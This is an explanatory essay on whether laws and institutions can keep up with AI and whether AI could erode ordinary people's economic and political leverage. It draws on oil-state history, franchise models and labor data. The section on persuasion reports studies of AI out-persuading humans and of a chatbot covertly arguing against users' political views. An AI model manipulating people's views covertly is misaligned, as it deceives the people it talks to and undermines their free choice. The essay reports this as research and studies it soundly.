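|---|---|
| Promoting adoption and investment | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment insurance or shorter hours | 2.3% |

More than half of these proposals would help AI spread faster. Only radical left parties mainly favored restriction, and governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to promote adoption. Compensation may be rare because few people have clearly lost their jobs to AI yet. But waiting for large losses before deciding how to pay for them is risky, as Germany's benefit cuts during the Depression showed.

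The European Union has the broadest AI law, but part of it has been delayed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release, and the rules for AI inside products such as machinery until August 2, 2028, according to Liu. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready.

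Congress has acted quickly on at least one narrow harm. The Take It Down Act, which passed the House 409 to 2 and became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The victims were easy to identify and hardly anyone defended the practice. On broader questions, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and auditing requirements.

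Some states have moved sooner. In September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, California required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that December. The same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but the next year it voted to postpone the law's start by five months. The California and New York laws give the public more information without giving workers a say in whether an employer adopts AI.

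Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met again in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Liu counts a response as substantive only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other support. By that test, the talks have not yet ended the lag.

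### Can developers slow down?

Developers could give institutions more time by delaying new systems. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities.

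The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the announcement does not bind its competitors. The delay may still be useful if it makes the next model safer, but it gives legislatures almost no extra time. Anthropic could also shorten or cancel the delay without asking anyone outside the company.

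### Can institutions use AI to act faster?

AI can already speed up the reading and drafting that take up much of officials' time. Chueri and Törnberg used a Google model to classify the 19,411 speeches in their study that might concern AI, and it took two days. Its labels matched their lead human coder's 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A labor ministry could use the same method to search company reports or job advertisements for early signs of displacement, which would help it notice harm sooner.

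In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool found nearly the same themes as officials had. In June of that year, the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant, but some employees told CNN that it cited studies that did not exist, so they had to check its work.

Drafting a rule faster does not speed up the public process that makes it legitimate. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain their decision, and a company can then challenge the rule in court. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough". An agency could use the time it saves to listen to the public more, or to issue more rules than the public can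 follow.

Companies and campaigners can use automation too. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make fake comments cheaper to write and harder to detect.

Taiwan has used AI to involve the public and still move quickly. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited about 450 randomly chosen people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked images of celebrities. They met in small online groups, where an AI moderator managed speaking turns. Four months later the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. Few voters stood to lose anything on this subject.

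## Does AI remove the leverage that ordinary people had?

Officials who can draft rules quickly still need a reason to draft them for ordinary people's benefit. In the past, part of the reason was often that employers and governments depended on those people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence in business, government administration and the security forces at about the same time.

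### The dependence argument

People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because businesses need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Both therefore have reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

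Earlier machines did not remove ordinary people's leverage. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still had to decide what to calculate. AI might be able to make that decision too. An employer who needed more work done could then run more copies of an AI system, which takes far less time than training people.

As AI did more of the work, governments would collect less tax from wages and more from AI profits, so they would have less reason to pay for schools. Automating government offices would remove many of the officials who now use their own judgment in applying the law. The change in the security forces could matter most, because even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to attack their neighbors. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. A government with automated weapons and surveillance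 would need far fewer people to obey its orders.

Ordinary people could lose their leverage without anyone planning it. A company that keeps expensive human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that automates slowly may fear falling behind its rivals. Redistribution would not restore the lost influence. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people might live well, but they would be relying on a government that no longer needed them much.

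Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could remove ordinary people's leverage, but they don't estimate how likely this is. Their conclusion also requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. If it took over office work but not nursing, construction or policing, millions of people could still strike or refuse orders.

### Two other routes to a similar conclusion

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) deliberately explores an unlikely worst case. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites extended the vote because they feared unrest. AI could make unrest easier to suppress, and also less disruptive because production would no longer need workers. Carvalho cites a finding by Martin Beraja and colleagues that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after protests and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

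AI might let owners do without ordinary customers, despite the common objection that owners will always need customers. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and sells cars to pay for food, clothes and household staff. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house, it no longer needs to sell anything, and the government has no sales to tax. Few families could withdraw from trade entirely, since robots need chips, metals and energy from many places, but a small group of owners might trade mainly with each other.

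In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for why democracies emerged and lasted, then asks whether automation would weaken each cause. Von Knebel concludes that automated labor and rising inequality threaten democracy most, and that automated armies and easier repression add to the threat. Von Knebel also argues that AI could help autocrats process information centrally, which Soviet planners did badly.

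Unlike Carvalho, von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites shared power, partly because countries with many armed citizens are not especially democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of this fear, since the Swing rioters influenced an election mainly by burning haystacks and breaking machines. The two works reach similar conclusions from partly conflicting histories, and neither is enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

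### AI in the franchise model

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, cheaper repression lowers μ, the share of wealth that survives a revolution, because rebels would lose more fighting automated police and weapons. AI could also take away poor people's wages. The table shows the earlier example with both changes, where 80 percent of people are poor and revolution is a threat in one year out of five. The rich receive whatever income the poor lose.

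| Situation | μ | Poor person's yearly income | Value of status quo | Value of revolution | Value of best handouts | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | Extends the vote |
| Cheaper repression | 0.15 | 1 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 | Nothing |
| Cheaper repression, half of income lost | 0.15 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.9 | Pays handouts |
| Cheaper repression, all income lost | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.4 | Extends the vote |
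| Very cheap repression, all income lost | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | Pays handouts |

People are more willing to revolt when they lose their income and less willing when they are easier to repress. When μ is 0.15, the elite can ignore people who keep their incomes, because they have too much to lose by revolting. If people have no income, they lose nothing by revolting and occasional handouts are not enough to stop them, so the elite has to extend the vote. In this model, mass unemployment alone would force the elite to share more power. The pessimistic conclusion depends on AI making revolt almost hopeless.

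In the model, poor people can threaten a revolution but not a strike, so it misses what they lose when employers stop needing them. It also assumes the vote can't be taken back, so it can't show whether people who already have it would keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson later built a model in which the rich can overthrow a democracy at some cost. In the example, each rich person's prospects are worth 36 more without democracy than with it. If the poor lose all their income to the rich, the difference grows to 48. AI could therefore increase the reward for ending democracy, but an attempt might still fail if soldiers, officials and judges resisted.

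### What oil does to governments

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens. It is the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI profits. Kuwait, for example, gives its citizens free health care and charges them no income tax. In May 2024 its ruler suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Kuwaitis remained well off but lost their main say in government.

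Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Ross found support for several explanations. Oil-rich governments could tax people less, which reduced demands for accountability, and spend more on benefits and favors. They also spent more on their armed forces, but the evidence that this hindered democracy was weaker.

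Oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons, such as their earlier history. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data back to 1800. They found no sign that oil kept countries authoritarian. Ross had reported in a footnote that the effect of oil lost statistical significance in a similar test.

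Andersen and Ross (2014) reply in *The Big Oil Change* that governments received little oil money for most of those two centuries. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Oil-producing countries then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. The difference also appears with Haber and Menaldo's own data and method, so their challenge holds for the earlier period but not for recent decades.

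There are regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbors.

### Would established democracies resemble Norway?

Norway gave nearly all men the vote in 1898 and women in 1913, decades before it discovered its first large oil field in 1969. It has remained a democracy and saves much of its oil revenue in a public fund. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites the fund as an example of sharing income that does not come from labor.

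Norway's experience fits a wider pattern. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. They suggest that citizens of Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States could already monitor and remove their leaders when the oil money arrived.

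This is the best historical evidence that established democracies could survive large AI profits. But Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades, while living largely on oil, before Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. He and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, then dismantled most of the limits on presidential power. Democratic institutions can help people control oil money only if they stay strong.

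Norway's government also continued to depend heavily on its people. Fuel exports were worth about 13 percent of the country's economy in 1995, according to Ross, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay substantial taxes, and about half of employees belong to unions. A government funded by oil still needs people to teach children, run ministries and police cities.

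Bahrain is a closer parallel to a government that can keep order without relying on its own people. In 2011, its monarchy suppressed large protests with a police force that included many foreign recruits, and with help from Saudi troops. Bahrain was not a democracy, so it can't show what would happen in one. Established democracies would probably resemble Norway if AI mainly changed where governments got their money. If AI also replaced most workers, officials and soldiers, Norway would be a much weaker guide.

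### Can people keep power with less leverage?

Voters could act while employers and governments still need them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It argues that governments should pass the tax while they still have reasons to. Carvalho recommends stronger competition policy, national AI systems outside the United States, and choosing some legislators by lottery.

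Acting early helps only if later governments cannot easily undo the result. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee the dividend. The governor cut the payment roughly in half in 2016, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Giving people shares in AI companies might protect them better than promising them payments, but a government could still tax or seize the shares.

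Another reply is that courts and political parties do not depend on the value of labor. Retired people, for example, cannot strike, but parties compete for their votes and seldom dare to cut their pensions. If everyone were in their position, parties would still have to compete for votes. This reply is strong as long as elections can remove a government. But someone must count the votes and enforce court rulings, and today that takes many thousands of people who can refuse unlawful orders. If AI did this work, fair counts and the enforcement of rulings would depend heavily on who could give it instructions.

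People may also remain necessary to direct AI systems. Even in AI research, where automation has gone unusually far, people still supervise the work. But ordinary people would keep their leverage this way only if supervision required many of them. If a few thousand engineers could supervise an economy's AI systems, they would have enormous leverage and most other people might have little. Electricians, miners and power-plant workers would keep some, at least until robots could replace them.

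### Jobs and wages in late 2026

American employers still need workers. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although employers cut 6,000 jobs overall that month. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off each month. Goldman also estimated that data-center construction had added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend.

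Labor's share of income gives the argument more support. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. The share for 2026 may be the first annual figure below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues cite a stable share of around 60 percent, but their measure also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. The two figures therefore do not show a sudden drop of ten points.

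Labor's share of income was falling before companies used modern AI, so AI has probably not caused most of the decline. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites a fall of about 5 percentage points in labor's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012. To study AI's effects on the European Union, it considers increases in private-sector automation of 1, 5 and 10 points, which it calls scenarios, not forecasts. Even the largest increase would leave workers with a substantial share of income.

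Wages can also rise while labor's share of national income falls. If that share drops from 60 to 50 percent while the economy grows by half, total pay rises by 25 percent. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialized countries, new technology that reduced labor's share would raise wages if markets were competitive. Labor's share does not directly measure leverage, either. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of national income but can ground every airliner, because nobody can quickly replace them.

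### Can AI change how people vote?

The vote gives people less power if whoever controls AI can easily change their minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested it on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election, but the result counts against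 the fear that chatbots can greatly change voters' views without their noticing. Rival parties can all use open persuasion, unless one of them controls the main AI systems.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models what a ruling group would do if persuasion became easy. The group needs majority support but does not know which policy it will want next year. If 80 percent of people support the present policy, reversing it means changing the minds of about 30 percent of the public. If opinion is evenly split, changing a few minds is enough, so the group benefits from keeping the public divided. When two rival groups alternate in power, each may instead push opinion far enough to one side that the other cannot easily reverse it. Competition between parties therefore might not leave voters free to make up their own minds. The model assumes, without testing, that persuasion works.

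### What would count for or against the argument

The argument is hard to test early. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every job. Good wages today therefore do not refute the argument. A further decline in democracy would not confirm it either, because democracy has weakened in many countries that still need their workers.

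Strikes are a better test. The four-year contract between American actors and the studios runs until 2030. If the studios can then make popular films with synthetic performers and refuse terms they accepted in 2026, the actors will have lost leverage. Similar losses in many other industries would support the argument, especially if displaced workers could not find other jobs where employers needed them. The argument would be weaker if unions in heavily automated industries kept winning good contracts.

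Changes in tax revenue and security forces would show whether governments still depend on people. Individual income and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024, and most of that money came from people's work. The argument that AI removes ordinary people's leverage would look stronger if this share fell sharply while taxes on AI profits grew, or if governments replaced large numbers of police and soldiers with automated systems.

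The strongest evidence would come from comparing people who lose their economic value with similar people who keep it. If governments cut benefits, ignored protests or restricted voting mainly where AI had replaced the most workers, ordinary people's power would seem to depend on their work being needed. The argument that AI removes their leverage would be much weaker if people in those places could still vote out a government and make its successor change course years after employers had stopped needing most of them.
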